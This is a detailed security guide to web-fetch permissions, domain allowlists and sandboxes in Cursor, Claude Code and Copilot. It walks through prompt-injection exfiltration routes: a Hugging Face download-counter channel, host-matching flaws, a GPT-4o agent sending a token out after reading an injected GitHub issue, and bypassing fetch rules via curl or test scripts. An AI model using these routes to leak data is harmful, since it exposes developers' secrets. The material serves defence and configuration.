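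Permanent URL approvals are also easy to miss when cleaning up, because `/reset-allowed-tools` doesn't remove them. The command withdraws permissions the user granted during the current session and clears the current project's saved tool approvals from `permissions-config.json`, but approved domains are stored in `allowedUrls`. To withdraw one, the user has to remove it from that list, which `/settings show allowedUrls` displays.

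The list may include domains that a developer approved in an older version of the CLI. Older versions kept user settings in `config.json`, and newer ones move them to `settings.json` automatically at startup, so the developer may never have opened the file that now contains those approvals.

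## When does Cursor ask, and what does "always allow" cover in each tool?

In Allowlist mode, Cursor asks before fetching from a site the user hasn't saved. New users start in Auto-review mode, where a reviewing model decides on most fetches and the user rarely sees a prompt. In the third mode, Run Everything, Cursor never asks.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, made by a company of the same name. Developers can also run the agent in a terminal through the Cursor CLI, which has its own permission rules.

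### The three run modes

Cursor's permission modes, called run modes, cover shell commands, MCP tools and the agent's Fetch tool, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A developer picks one mode for all three, so they can't approve fetches by hand while leaving shell commands to the reviewing model.

| Run mode | Fetch from a saved domain | Fetch from any other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Runs, or goes to the reviewing model | The reviewing model decides |
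| Allowlist | Runs | Prompt |
| Run Everything | Runs | Runs |

The first cell is vague because Cursor's descriptions differ. *Run Modes* says allowlisted calls run immediately in Auto-review, but Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, mentions only the terminal and MCP allowlists when describing which calls run immediately. A fetch from a saved domain may therefore still go to the reviewing model.

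When the reviewing model blocks a fetch, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Cursor prompts the user only if the agent decides the fetch still makes sense. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, reports that about 7% of Auto-review chats are interrupted at least once, counting all kinds of tool calls. A fetch prompt in this mode deserves a closer look than one in Allowlist mode, because a model has already blocked the request.

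Cursor recommends Auto-review for most people, and Allowlist for those who want strict control. Auto-review can become unavailable if an organization blocks Claude 4.5 Haiku, the reviewer's backup model, so some teams get Allowlist without choosing it.

When a fetch prompt appears, the agent may already have read files outside the project. By default, Cursor lets the agent read anywhere on the machine without approval, whereas Claude Code in Manual mode asks before reading outside the project folder. Cursor 3.23, released on October 1, 2026, added a Workspace setting that makes it ask too, but users have to turn it on. Without that setting, the fetch prompt may be the only safeguard against the agent sending a website a password saved in the developer's home folder.

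### What changed in 2026

Cursor 3.5 deprecated the Ask Every Time mode on May 22, 2026, and new users can no longer choose it. They can get the same behavior by using Allowlist mode with an empty allowlist. A week later, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. Auto-review reached the CLI on June 22, according to the copy of Cursor's changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

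Existing users kept their old mode at first, but Cursor encouraged them to switch. The approval card for terminal commands included a pre-ticked box labeled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking Run without unticking it changed the run mode for all later calls. Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, objected that a single approval shouldn't override a mode the user had deliberately chosen. Cursor's staff called the box an intentional nudge, but agreed it wasn't clear enough about consent.

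In a second thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user said they had set the mode back to Allowlist at least ten times, and that one of the commands that ran without approval had deleted a database. A staff member replied that Auto-review is safer for most people on Allowlist, who "simply click Run on every command". That may be true of those people, but it's a poor reason to change the mode for someone who does read the commands.

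A developer who approved a routine test run with the box ticked could also lose the prompts for web fetches, because one mode covers both. Nothing on the card was about the web. To prevent this, a user can untick the box before clicking Run or choose "Stop suggesting Auto-review" from the card's menu. If the mode has already changed, the user also has to set it back under Settings > Agents > Approvals & Execution.

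### What permissions.json can and can't control

Developers can keep some of the editor's approvals in a file called `permissions.json`. They can put it in `~/.cursor`, where it applies to every project, or in the `.cursor` folder of one project. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* documents three fields:

- `mcpAllowlist` names MCP tools that can run without approval.
- `terminalAllowlist` does the same for shell commands.
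- `autoRun` holds instructions to the reviewing model in plain English.

None of these fields is a list of fetch domains. Cursor ignores any field it doesn't recognize, so a guessed name such as `fetchAllowlist` will have no effect and produce no error. The editor has a fetch allowlist, but users add to it from the prompt that appears when the agent tries to fetch a page.

The instructions in `autoRun` can mention fetches. For example, a developer could write:

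```json
{
  "autoRun": {
    "block_instructions": [
      "Fetches from file-sharing sites should go through approval first.",
      "Fetches with a long random-looking string in the address should go through approval first."
    ]
  }
}
```

A domain rule can't express the second instruction. But Cursor describes these instructions as steering rather than enforcement, and they have no effect outside Auto-review.

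A project's file can also contain `allow_instructions`, which make the reviewing model more likely to approve certain calls. Cursor combines these with the user's own instructions, so a downloaded project could include an instruction that favors approving fetches from a stranger's server. The model still runs its safety check, but the file is worth reading before starting the agent in someone else's project. If the developer's team has set its own instructions, Cursor ignores those in both local files.

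Cursor calls the allowlists and instructions in this file "best-effort convenience" and says they are not a security boundary. Cursor's *Agent Security* says much the same about run modes in general, including how they handle fetches. An October 2025 version already said the allowlist was not a security control. The warning is easiest to understand for shell commands, since an agent can write one command in many ways, but a saved list of domains isn't a reliable way to keep secrets from leaking either.

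### Fetch rules in the Cursor CLI

The CLI does have written rules for fetches. Cursor's *Permissions* gives three kinds of pattern:

| Pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `WebFetch(example.com)` | That exact domain |
| `WebFetch(*.example.com)` | Its subdomains, such as docs.example.com |
| `WebFetch(*)` | Every domain |

A developer can put these in an allow list or a deny list. If no allow rule matches, the CLI asks before each fetch, or presumably leaves the decision to the reviewing model in Auto-review. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so this configuration opens the subdomains of example.com except for one:

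```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["WebFetch(*.example.com)"],
    "deny": ["WebFetch(files.example.com)"]
  }
}
```

As in Claude Code, the opposite arrangement, a broad deny rule with a narrow allow rule, doesn't work.

The CLI reads these rules from `~/.cursor/cli-config.json`, which covers all projects, and from `.cursor/cli.json` inside a project. Someone else's project can therefore include its own allow rules, so that file is also worth checking before running the agent there.

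At a fetch prompt, the user can press Tab to choose "Always allow" for the domain. The CLI then saves the rule to the global config file, even if the project has its own. In May 2026, a user reported in *Cli: Permission allowlist written to global config* that the same prompt kept coming back after this choice. The project's file had a permissions section with a single rule about a shell command, and this section overrode the global allow list. A staff member confirmed the cause and logged it as a bug.

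The extra prompts are harmless, but a developer who sees the prompt again will probably conclude that "Always allow" didn't work, even though the rule is active in every project that has no permissions section. Until Cursor changes this, the developer can fix it by adding the rule to the project's file by hand and deleting the global one.

### How friction leads to a broader setting

In early 2026, a user complained in the Cursor forum post *Web lookups now require authorization per site?* that an update had made each site need its own allowlist entry. Before the update, the user had allowlisted web fetching as a whole, and the agent could read any page. The user called per-site approval "pretty useless" and asked for a choice between allowing all web access and allowing none.

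A staff member replied that the change was intentional, because it gives users precise control over which sites the agent can contact. They still suggested switching the agent to full auto-run, but warned that it could then contact any site and send data without confirmation. They said wildcard support in the allowlist would be a feature request.

The user had wanted fewer prompts for web pages. In today's Cursor, Run Everything removes every prompt but also runs all shell commands and MCP tools unchecked, so following similar advice now would remove far more checks than the user wanted. It would also go against Cursor's written guidance. Cursor advised against Run Everything in its October 2025 documentation, and by May 2026 it was telling users never to use it.

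The thread doesn't record whether the user switched, and one exchange can't show how often people do. But the editor offered approval only for one site at a time or for everything, so users who found the first too tedious were pushed toward the second. In the CLI, `WebFetch(*)` would have met the request without affecting shell commands, though it would still have let the agent send data to any site. Auto-review, released a few months later, gives these users another option.

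After the warning, the user agreed that data theft was a real problem and suggested that Cursor could give each domain a trust score, or could treat following an existing link differently from fetching an address that the model had altered. The second idea is close to the restriction in Anthropic's API fetch tool, which accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Treating the two kinds of fetch differently would spare the user many prompts for ordinary links while still catching a key newly inserted into an address.

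A careful user describes the same friction in *Add domain path wildcards to web fetching allowlist*. They left GitHub off their allowlist because it contains so much text from strangers, so they had to keep approving pages from the same trusted projects. The editor's allowlist accepts domains and subdomains but not paths, so the only rule that would have stopped these prompts was one approving all of GitHub.

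### One approval in each tool

Suppose a developer is working on a hobby project when the agent asks to fetch `https://example.com`, and the developer chooses the permanent option, whatever the tool calls it. The table shows what that choice covers in each tool. For VS Code, it assumes the Copilot harness.

| Tool | http as well? | Subdomains? | Every path? | Which projects? | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
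| Claude Code | Yes, but it switches the request to https | No | Yes | The current repository | Delete the rule in `/permissions` |
| Copilot in VS Code | No | No | Yes | All projects on the same machine | "Chat: Manage Tool Approval" |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes | All projects | Remove the domain from `allowedUrls` in `~/.copilot/settings.json` |
| Cursor editor | Not documented | Not documented | Yes | Not documented | Probably in Cursor's settings, with its other allowlists |
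| Cursor CLI | Probably, as the rule names no scheme | No | Yes | All, except those with their own permissions section | Delete the rule from `~/.cursor/cli-config.json` |

All of these approvals cover every path on the site, although the developer saw only one address. Anthropic says Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. For a fetch, this means the option names the domain, and the developer has to work out how much that includes.

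The tools differ most in how far the approval extends beyond the current project. On Monday, the developer opens an employer's private repository, and the agent tries to fetch `https://example.com/search?q=pagination`. Claude Code in Manual mode asks again, because it saved the weekend's rule only for the hobby project. Both versions of Copilot contact the site without asking, and the Cursor CLI does too, unless the employer's repository has its own permissions section.

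For someone who works on both public and confidential code, Claude Code's per-repository approvals are the safest, because approving a site in a public repository doesn't approve it in a confidential one. The developer sees a few more prompts, since even a harmless documentation site needs approval once in each repository. In the other tools, a developer can get a similar result by approving fetches one at a time or for a session, and permanently allowing only sites that would be acceptable in every project.

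Approvals are easiest to revoke in Claude Code and VS Code, which have commands for reviewing saved permissions. The two CLIs store them in settings files. Each tool keeps its own record, so a developer who stops trusting example.com has to remove it from every tool that saved it.

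## How can data leak through a domain that the rules allow?

Data can leak through an allowed domain when strangers can publish on the host or see how often their files are requested, when a saved rule covers more than the developer needs, or when the tool parses an address incorrectly and treats another host as the allowed one. The last is a programming error, and Anthropic and Microsoft have fixed the cases described here. The other two are harder to fix because the tool is following the rule correctly.

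### Hosts that strangers share

A developer who allows docs.python.org is trusting the one organization that runs the site and decides what appears on it. GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, each run their own servers, but anyone with an account can add pages, and a rule for the whole host covers every page.

Strangers can publish in bulk on such hosts. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes attackers who used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web apps that users host on the site) and 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote fake game cheats. One installer contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. The campaign targeted gamers rather than coding agents, but a rule that allows github.com would also allow its GitHub pages.

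A stranger's page can bring a prompt injection into the agent's context. Getting data out is harder, because the request goes to the company that runs the host, and strangers can't normally read its server logs. An attacker needs some trace of the request that is visible from outside, such as a download counter, which lets anyone who can see it learn that a request arrived.

### The Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code

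In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed a leak of this kind, listed as CVE-2026-54316 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the advisory's entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Claude Code's list of pre-approved sites included huggingface.co by host name only. WebFetch could therefore request any path on the site without a prompt, including files in a repository that an attacker controlled.

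Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. To exploit this, an attacker first had to get their own text into the agent's context (a prompt injection). That text could make the agent encode data in its requests, and the attacker could then recover the data from the download counts. According to the advisory, the leaked data could include files, command output and environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start, often including passwords).

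With a download counter, the pattern of requests carries the information, so none of the addresses needs to contain the secret. In the earlier example, a careful reader could spot the 40-character key in the query string. Here, each address can be the ordinary address of a configuration file on a reputable site, and a developer who saw the requests one at a time would have little reason to refuse any of them.

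A limit on address length wouldn't have helped either, though the channel is probably slow. A random key of 40 letters and digits holds about 238 bits, so leaking it at one bit per request would take 238 requests. A better encoding would need fewer, but a password would still be easier to steal this way than a large codebase.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163. It scores 6.0 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and GitLab's advisory database lists it at 6.5 on the older version 3.1. Both scores count as medium. Red Hat, a Linux company that keeps its own ratings, scores it 5.3 because it considers the attack more complex. In all three ratings, the possible loss of confidentiality is high and there is no damage to data or service.

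Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) dates version 2.1.163, which fixed the flaw, to June 4. The advisory appeared about two weeks later, on June 17, and the CVE entry on June 23. By then, anyone with automatic updates had the new version.

Until the day before that fix, developers couldn't block Hugging Face with a domain rule, because Claude Code didn't apply users' rules to its built-in sites. The built-in approval also bypassed `--allowedTools`, the option that lists what the agent may do without asking.

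*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged demonstrated the same class of flaw in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August. Meged is from Novee Security, the company thanked in the advisory.

The advisory doesn't specify whether Anthropic removed the host from the list or narrowed the entry to certain paths. Either way, the fix only affects the built-in list. A developer who chooses "don't ask again" for huggingface.co saves a rule for the same bare host name, which restores the same exposure on any version. The advisory classes the flaw as a "permissive list of allowed inputs", which also describes the developer's rule.

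### Rules that are wider than the task

UpGuard (2026), a security company, looked at how many developers save rules like this. It collected 18,470 unique copies of `.claude/settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code keeps "don't ask again" rules, from public GitHub repositories, and counted the permissions in them. The numbers of files here are approximate and follow from the percentages:

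| What the settings file contained | Share of files | Number of files |
|---|---|---|
| A fetch rule with a wildcard or a broad domain such as github.com | 11.4% | 2,100 |
| A rule that allows any `curl` command, which can also send data to websites | 21.3% | 3,900 |
| Any deny rule | 1.1% | 200 |

UpGuard concludes that a significant proportion of Claude Code's users put convenience ahead of long-term security. The figures support a weaker conclusion.

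The 11.4% combines narrow rules with very broad ones. A rule for `github.com` allows one host, while a wildcard for all domains allows the whole web, and UpGuard doesn't say how many files had each. Some of the wildcards may not have worked, because the study dates from January 2026, months before fetch rules supported them. A developer who wrote `WebFetch(domain:*)` that January would have kept seeing prompts, and may have forgotten the rule by the time an update made it work.

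Developers who have a rule allowing github.com aren't necessarily careless. If the agent asks to read one project's page on GitHub and the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for the whole host, because its domain rules can't cover only part of one. Anthropic also uses `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` as an example in its documentation, where it advises developers to block `curl` and allow chosen domains through WebFetch instead.

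The 1.1% figure is also less alarming than it looks. Claude Code's fetch prompt can save an allow rule but never a deny rule, so a settings file filled only through prompts will contain only allow rules. Developers who write deny rules have good reason to put them in their user settings, which cover every project, or in the project settings that a team shares, and UpGuard didn't count either file.

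UpGuard acknowledges that developers normally keep this file out of their repositories, so the sample consists of people who published it, by accident or because they saw nothing sensitive in it. Many of the repositories could be hobby projects that contain no secrets. Developers who give only one-time approvals may have no such file. UpGuard also sells security products, so it has an interest in finding risky behavior, although its method was simple enough for someone else to repeat.

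The study found that around 2,100 of these files had a fetch rule that allowed much more than one project's documentation, and that such rules were common enough for an attacker to plan around. It didn't measure how often these rules led to leaks or other harm, or what share of all Claude Code users have one.

If a developer publishes the agent's permissions file, an attacker can see which hosts the agent may contact without asking, and so knows which shared host to publish on. UpGuard found 8,341 permissions in published files that included a username from the developer's machine, usually as part of a file path, and some revealed the developer's legal name or employer.

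A fetch rule can also permit more than fetching. Anthropic explains that a `domain:` allow rule in Claude Code normally lets sandboxed shell commands reach the domain too, so a developer who only wants the agent to read a few pages may also be letting programs upload files there. Similarly, Microsoft says that when Copilot has access to an allowed service, it may be able to make changes and deployments as well as read. A developer's machine often holds the credentials needed for these changes and deployments.

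### When the tool misreads an address

To apply a domain rule, the tool has to work out which host an address leads to. The reliable way is to parse the address according to the standard and compare only the host with the rule. A programmer can instead compare the raw text, for example by checking whether the address starts with a trusted name or contains it. This shortcut gives the right answer for nearly every address that people use, so ordinary testing may not reveal the mistake.

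Suppose the trusted host is docs.example.com. The table compares the two shortcuts with a proper check. "Starts with" refers to the text after `https://`.

| Address | Starts with the trusted name? | Contains the trusted name? | Is the host the trusted name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/guide` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `https://docs.example.com.example.net/guide` | Yes | Yes | No |
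| `https://example.net/docs.example.com` | No | Yes | No |

The last two addresses lead to servers under example.net. The domain's owner can put any text before the domain name or in the path after it, including somebody else's host name.

Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code had the "starts with" problem in its check of built-in trusted sites. It used `startsWith()`, a standard function that compares the beginning of a text, according to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-24052. Automatic updates had already delivered the fix when the advisory came out on February 3, 2026.

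This flaw would have let an attacker see more than the Hugging Face one did. The attacker would have run the server, so they could have read the whole address, including the query string, without needing a counter. It scores 7.1 (high) on the same CVSS version that gives the Hugging Face flaw 6.0. The ratings differ only in the entry for whether an attack depends on particular conditions. That difference may make the Hugging Face flaw look somewhat less severe than it is, since in both cases the attacker has to get the agent to request the address.

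VS Code had a similar weakness in 2025. Microsoft's *VS Code - Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* attributes it to how the editor handled glob patterns (text patterns with wildcards) in its Trusted Domains list. According to GitHub, the editor compared the address with a regular expression, another kind of text pattern, instead of parsing it properly. An address could pass if a trusted name appeared in its path, as in the last row of the table.

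At the time, Copilot's fetch tool skipped its prompt for any site on that list. A GitHub researcher tested the risk by putting instructions in a GitHub issue and asking Copilot about the issue. The model, GPT-4o, read an access token from a file on the researcher's machine and sent it to an outside server without asking for confirmation. The researcher later found that the editor's built-in Simple Browser, a tool meant for testing local sites, could also send data out without approval. Both tools now ask before opening a new address.

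INCIBE's *CVE-2025-21264* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the VS Code flaw to May 13, 2025, and rates it 7.1. Version 1.100.1 fixed the flaw. FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025), a notice published the next day for users of that operating system, lists all earlier versions as affected.

Microsoft's advisory doesn't clearly explain how the company repaired the comparison itself. It says the fix checks the address of a repository that the user wants to clone, but this description has no obvious connection with fetching pages and may be left over from another advisory. Microsoft also stopped using the Trusted Domains list for chat.

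### How Trusted Domains came back

Until May 2025, VS Code checked the Trusted Domains list when a user clicked a link to an outside site, when Copilot's fetch tool requested a page, and when the chat displayed an image from the web. The flaw led Microsoft to review these uses. It kept the list for links but stopped using it in chat, reasoning that chat raises wider security concerns than opening a page in a browser.

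From version 1.100.1, the fetch tool needed the user's approval once per session for each address, whatever its domain, unless the user had chosen to approve fetches automatically. The chat also stopped loading any images from the web. This closed another way for data to leak, because a program has to request an image from the server before displaying it.

The separation didn't last. According to VS Code's November 2026 documentation, the Local harness again skips request approval for sites on the list, but it still requires response approval.

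This arrangement can't be older than November 12, 2025, because VS Code introduced the separate approval for responses in that day's release. Microsoft's *November 2025 Insiders (version 1.107)* (2025), the notes for the next preview version, describes two more changes to fetch approvals that month. On November 12, the preview began to automatically approve addresses that appeared in the user's chat message. On November 21, it replaced approvals for a session or workspace with saved approvals for an address or domain. The notes don't mention Trusted Domains, so it's unclear which release restored the list.

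Automatic approval for addresses in the user's message is fairly safe, since an address that existed before the model read a secret can't contain that secret. But the user may not have chosen the address. Developers paste error logs and bug reports into the chat, and an address in pasted text may lead to a stranger's page.

Bringing back the Trusted Domains list is harder to justify. The response prompt gives the user a chance to catch a prompt injection in the page, but by then the server has already received any secret in the address. Microsoft's reason for separating chat from the list in 2025 still applies to the risk of leaking data this way.

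Developers may also trust more sites than they realize. According to GitHub's account of the flaw, the default list included every subdomain of github.com and microsoft.com. If those defaults haven't changed, a Local session can contact gist.github.com without a request prompt, and anyone can publish text and code there. Developers who still use the Local harness can check the list with VS Code's Manage Trusted Domains command.

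Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns against assuming that every harness uses the Trusted Domains list or asks for review of the returned content. In the newer Copilot harness, users approve web fetches by host, so removing a site from Trusted Domains may not restore the prompt. The developer should also check for a saved approval.

### Would path rules help?

A rule for `github.com/organisation/*` would let an agent read one organization's repositories without approving the rest of GitHub. Developers have asked for this. The Cursor user who kept GitHub off their allowlist, in *Add domain path wildcards to web fetching allowlist*, wanted to write `github.com/posthog/*` to approve the repositories of PostHog, a software company. Not every tool can store such a rule:

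| Tool | Can an allow rule cover only `github.com/organisation/*`? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, but a hook can check the path |
| Copilot in VS Code | Yes, if the developer writes it in `chat.tools.urls.autoApprove` |
| Copilot CLI | Yes, with a wildcard at the end of the path |
| Cursor editor | No, only domains and subdomains |
| Cursor CLI | No, only domains and subdomains |

Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's machine, has a firewall whose allowlist also accepts both domains and individual URLs. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* describes these controls and gives the risk of data leaks as a reason for limiting internet access.

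A path rule would have blocked the Hugging Face attack as the advisory describes it. If Claude Code had pre-approved only the repositories of a few known organizations, a request for a file in the attacker's repository would have triggered a prompt in Manual mode. Path rules would also keep out most pages that strangers publish under their own account names, which is a large improvement over approving everything on a host with millions of accounts.

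Rules that allow only an organization's path work less well against prompt injection on GitHub, because strangers can write inside that path. A bug report on a public project appears under `github.com/organization/project/issues`, which the rule covers. A developer could allow only each project's code, but coding agents often need the bug reports too. Even the code may include text from outside contributors, though someone in the organization has usually had a chance to review it.

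The wildcard also lets data through, because an agent could add a secret key after `github.com/organisation/` and the rule would still match. GitHub would then receive the key, which would be harmful if it ended up in a log. Anthropic warns users of its own fetch tool that website publishers may retain data passed to them in a URL. An attacker who doesn't control that part of the site would normally be unable to read the key without a public trace of the request. Download counts could provide one if the host publishes them for everyone's files, and a path rule wouldn't prevent that. On a popular project, other people's downloads would make the signal harder to read.

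Paths are also harder to check than hosts. The same page can have several valid addresses, because a path may contain encoded characters or a `..`, which moves up one level. A tool that checks only the beginning of an address could accept one that starts in the approved organization but leads somewhere else. The tool has to convert the path to a standard form first and interpret the address the same way as the program that sends the request. Otherwise, it can make the same error with paths that Claude Code and VS Code made with hosts.

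Redirects can also get around a path rule, because an approved page might redirect to another account on the same site. WebFetch automatically follows redirects that stay on the same host, which is reasonable when the developer has approved the host. To enforce a path rule, the tool would need to check the new path before following the redirect. A hook that adds path rules to Claude Code can miss the redirect, because the hook checks the address in the model's call, and WebFetch may then follow a same-host redirect without making another call.

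A developer who writes a path rule for github.com may need a second one for raw.githubusercontent.com, where GitHub serves files as plain text. Agents often fetch from this host because its pages contain only the file. It serves files from every public repository, so a rule that allows the whole host is as broad as one that allows all of github.com. The path starts with the organization's name on both hosts, so the same kind of pattern works.

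Anthropic's API fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This stops the model from adding a key to an address, which a path rule with a wildcard can't prevent. The restriction is weaker against a channel like the Hugging Face counter, where the address doesn't have to contain anything new. An attacker's text could supply the addresses in advance and leave the agent to choose among them. A path rule could block those requests if they led outside the approved organization, so the two restrictions would work better together than either alone.

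## Do fetch rules still hold when the agent can run shell commands?

Fetch rules apply only to the fetch tool, so an agent that can run shell commands can request the same address with another program. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that WebFetch rules alone don't prevent network access if the agent can also run curl, a common program for making web requests. A sandbox can close much of this gap by limiting the connections that commands make. But Claude Code and Copilot leave the sandbox off by default, and in Claude Code a rule that allows fetches from a site normally lets sandboxed commands contact that site too.

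### Other ways to make the same request

Suppose a developer has written a WebFetch deny rule for files.example.com in Claude Code and hasn't turned on the sandbox. If the model calls WebFetch with an address on that host, the call fails. If it runs curl with the same address, Claude Code checks the command only against the rules for Bash, its shell tool. The curl request carries the same host, path and query string as the WebFetch request would have. Curl can also upload a whole file, so limits on address length don't restrict how much data the model can send.

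A shell command can contact a site without including its address. When the agent runs `npm test`, a common way to run a JavaScript project's tests, the test code can contact any site. An agent with a browser tool can also open a page or type text into a form.

In Manual mode, Claude Code runs certain read-only commands without asking, such as `cat`, which displays a file, but it prompts before running `curl` unless a rule allows it. How much a fetch rule protects therefore depends on what the developer has allowed in the shell.

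### What Claude Code's command rules can check

A command rule in Claude Code, such as `Bash(npm test *)`, matches the text of a command. If the agent joins several commands on one line, each one needs approval, so a rule for running tests doesn't approve a curl command that follows the tests.

Permission rules for shell commands are better at controlling which program runs than which site it contacts. Anthropic calls rules meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule for limiting curl to GitHub addresses, which doesn't match a command that puts an option before the address, uses https where the rule has http, or keeps the address in a variable. If an allow rule doesn't match a command, the developer usually just sees an extra prompt, but a command that a deny rule misses can run if another rule or the permission mode allows it.

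Anthropic advises developers to block curl and use WebFetch instead. This helps with the commands an agent usually writes, but a deny rule doesn't catch every way of starting a program. If the restriction must hold, Anthropic tells developers to add the sandbox's network list. A hook can inspect the whole command and apply stricter checks, but if the command is `npm test`, the hook, like a deny rule, can't check the requests that the tests will make.

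### How many developers have allowed almost any command

Many Claude Code users have command rules that make their fetch rules easy to get around. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, such as one allowing every Python command.

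If a rule allows every command for an interpreter such as Python, the agent can write a program that sends data to a website and run it without a prompt. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

The announcement is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users had allowed almost anything, and hardly anyone had only narrow rules. If they are shares of those who had created a rule, about 24% of active users had allowed almost anything. The wording fits the first interpretation better, but it would be surprising if so few people had only narrow rules, such as one for running tests.

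Even 24% is a large share. UpGuard similarly found that 21.3% of published settings files allowed any curl command. Anthropic's figures don't measure how often these rules led to a leak either.

Anthropic published its figures in an article promoting auto mode. The broad rules that auto mode sets aside stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

The figures may also leave out rules that look narrow but let the agent run arbitrary code. If a developer allows `npm test` and the agent can edit the test files, it can put any code into a test and then run it. Anthropic similarly warns that if a developer exempts a command from the sandbox and that command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script first.

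### Copilot CLI looks for addresses in commands

Copilot CLI applies its URL permissions to shell commands by using GitHub's list of programs that access the network, including curl and wget. When the agent runs one of them, the CLI checks any web addresses it finds in the command. If a developer denies files.example.com, the CLI should therefore catch an ordinary curl request to that host. A WebFetch rule in Claude Code wouldn't catch that request with the sandbox off.

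According to GitHub's documentation, the CLI doesn't detect addresses that a command reads from a file or an environment variable, and it may miss disguised addresses. Presumably it also doesn't search commands that run programs outside GitHub's list. The command in the `npm test` example contains no address, even if the tests contact a dozen sites.

The address search is useful against ordinary mistakes, such as an agent that pastes an error message into a curl request. It is much weaker against a prompt injection written by someone who knows how the search works. This weakness matters most in scripted runs with `--allow-tool='shell'`, which lets the agent run any command without asking. The search may be the only check on where those commands send data, unless the developer has set up a sandbox.

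VS Code has separate settings for web addresses and terminal commands, so an entry in `chat.tools.urls.autoApprove` doesn't restrict a program that the agent starts in the terminal. VS Code can approve terminal commands by matching their text, but describes this as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because it can't reliably parse commands in every shell.

### Browser tools have their own checks

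GitHub turned on browser tools by default in VS Code when they became generally available in mid-2026. They let the agent open pages, click, type and run scripted sequences of actions. Pages the agent opens itself run in a fresh session without the user's cookies, so they don't inherit the user's logins. The agent can still send data to any site that doesn't require a login.

Approval prompts also apply to VS Code's built-in browser. Administrators can cover more than a fetch rule does by turning on `chat.agent.networkFilter` and listing allowed and denied domains, which restricts both the agent's web access and the browser. After changing the lists, it's best to restart VS Code so that new browser sessions use them.

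Cursor's Browser Protection setting stops the agent from running browser tools automatically. Cursor says the setting can require approval even when the run mode would otherwise allow the call. A prompt for a browser action needs as much care as a fetch prompt, because typing into a search box can send a secret key to the same server that a fetch could.

### What a sandbox checks

A fetch rule applies before a tool call, when the agent asks for an address, while a sandbox applies as a command runs. In Claude Code, the operating system blocks a sandboxed command from connecting directly to the network. The command has to use a proxy, a program that passes on its traffic and checks the host against a list of allowed domains. The same limits apply to any programs the command starts, so they cover requests from the tests that `npm test` runs.

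The proxy has access to less of each request than the fetch tool does. By default it doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect the path, the query string or an uploaded file. It also relies on the host name that the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use this to reach a host outside the list.

The products differ in what they include in the sandbox and how much of the web they open by default:

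| | Claude Code | Copilot CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | No | Yes in Auto-review, for commands that can run in it |
| Which hosts can commands reach at first? | None without approval, apart from those in fetch rules | Any internet host | Nearly 100 listed domains |
| Does its host list limit the fetch tool? | No | Yes, when fetches use the sandbox's proxy | No |
| Does it cover local MCP servers? | No | Yes, by default | No |

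The Claude Code column doesn't apply to native Windows, where the sandbox isn't available. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has set `failIfUnavailable`.

A sandbox could cover both the terminal and the fetch tool, as it does in Zed, another code editor with a built-in agent.

#### An open network in Copilot's sandbox

Copilot's sandbox leaves network access open by default, though a developer may turn it on expecting it to stop leaks. Microsoft tells VS Code users to configure network access separately.

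Turning on the sandbox may reduce the number of permission prompts. In VS Code's Copilot harness, the agent can run a sandboxed command without a prompt even if the developer has a terminal rule that requires one. The sandbox limits which files the command can read, but normally lets it read the project's own files. If the developer leaves the network open, the command could send those files anywhere without a prompt.

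According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, once a user adds an allow rule for one host, Copilot CLI blocks every host that no allow rule covers, except for some local connections. Programs on macOS and Linux can't avoid the host rules by connecting directly, but a program on Windows can if it ignores the proxy settings.

#### What Cursor opens by default

Cursor's sandbox starts with a list of domains, allowed by default, that developers often need to install software. The list includes package registries such as npmjs.org and pypi.org, and large shared sites such as github.com and gitlab.com. Without such a list, many routine installations would fail or need approval.

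The list also includes `*.googleapis.com` and `*.cloudflarestorage.com`, which cover services where Google and Cloudflare customers can store files. Anyone can become a customer, so an attacker could own some of the storage that a command can reach. If that storage accepts uploads, the attacker could receive the file itself instead of having to reconstruct data from download counts, as in the Hugging Face flaw.

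Developers can remove the defaults by choosing the "sandbox.json Only" network mode, which limits commands to the domains listed in `sandbox.json`. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, deny entries take precedence over allow entries, and the sandbox ignores the path in an address, so an entry can't cover only one organization's part of GitHub.

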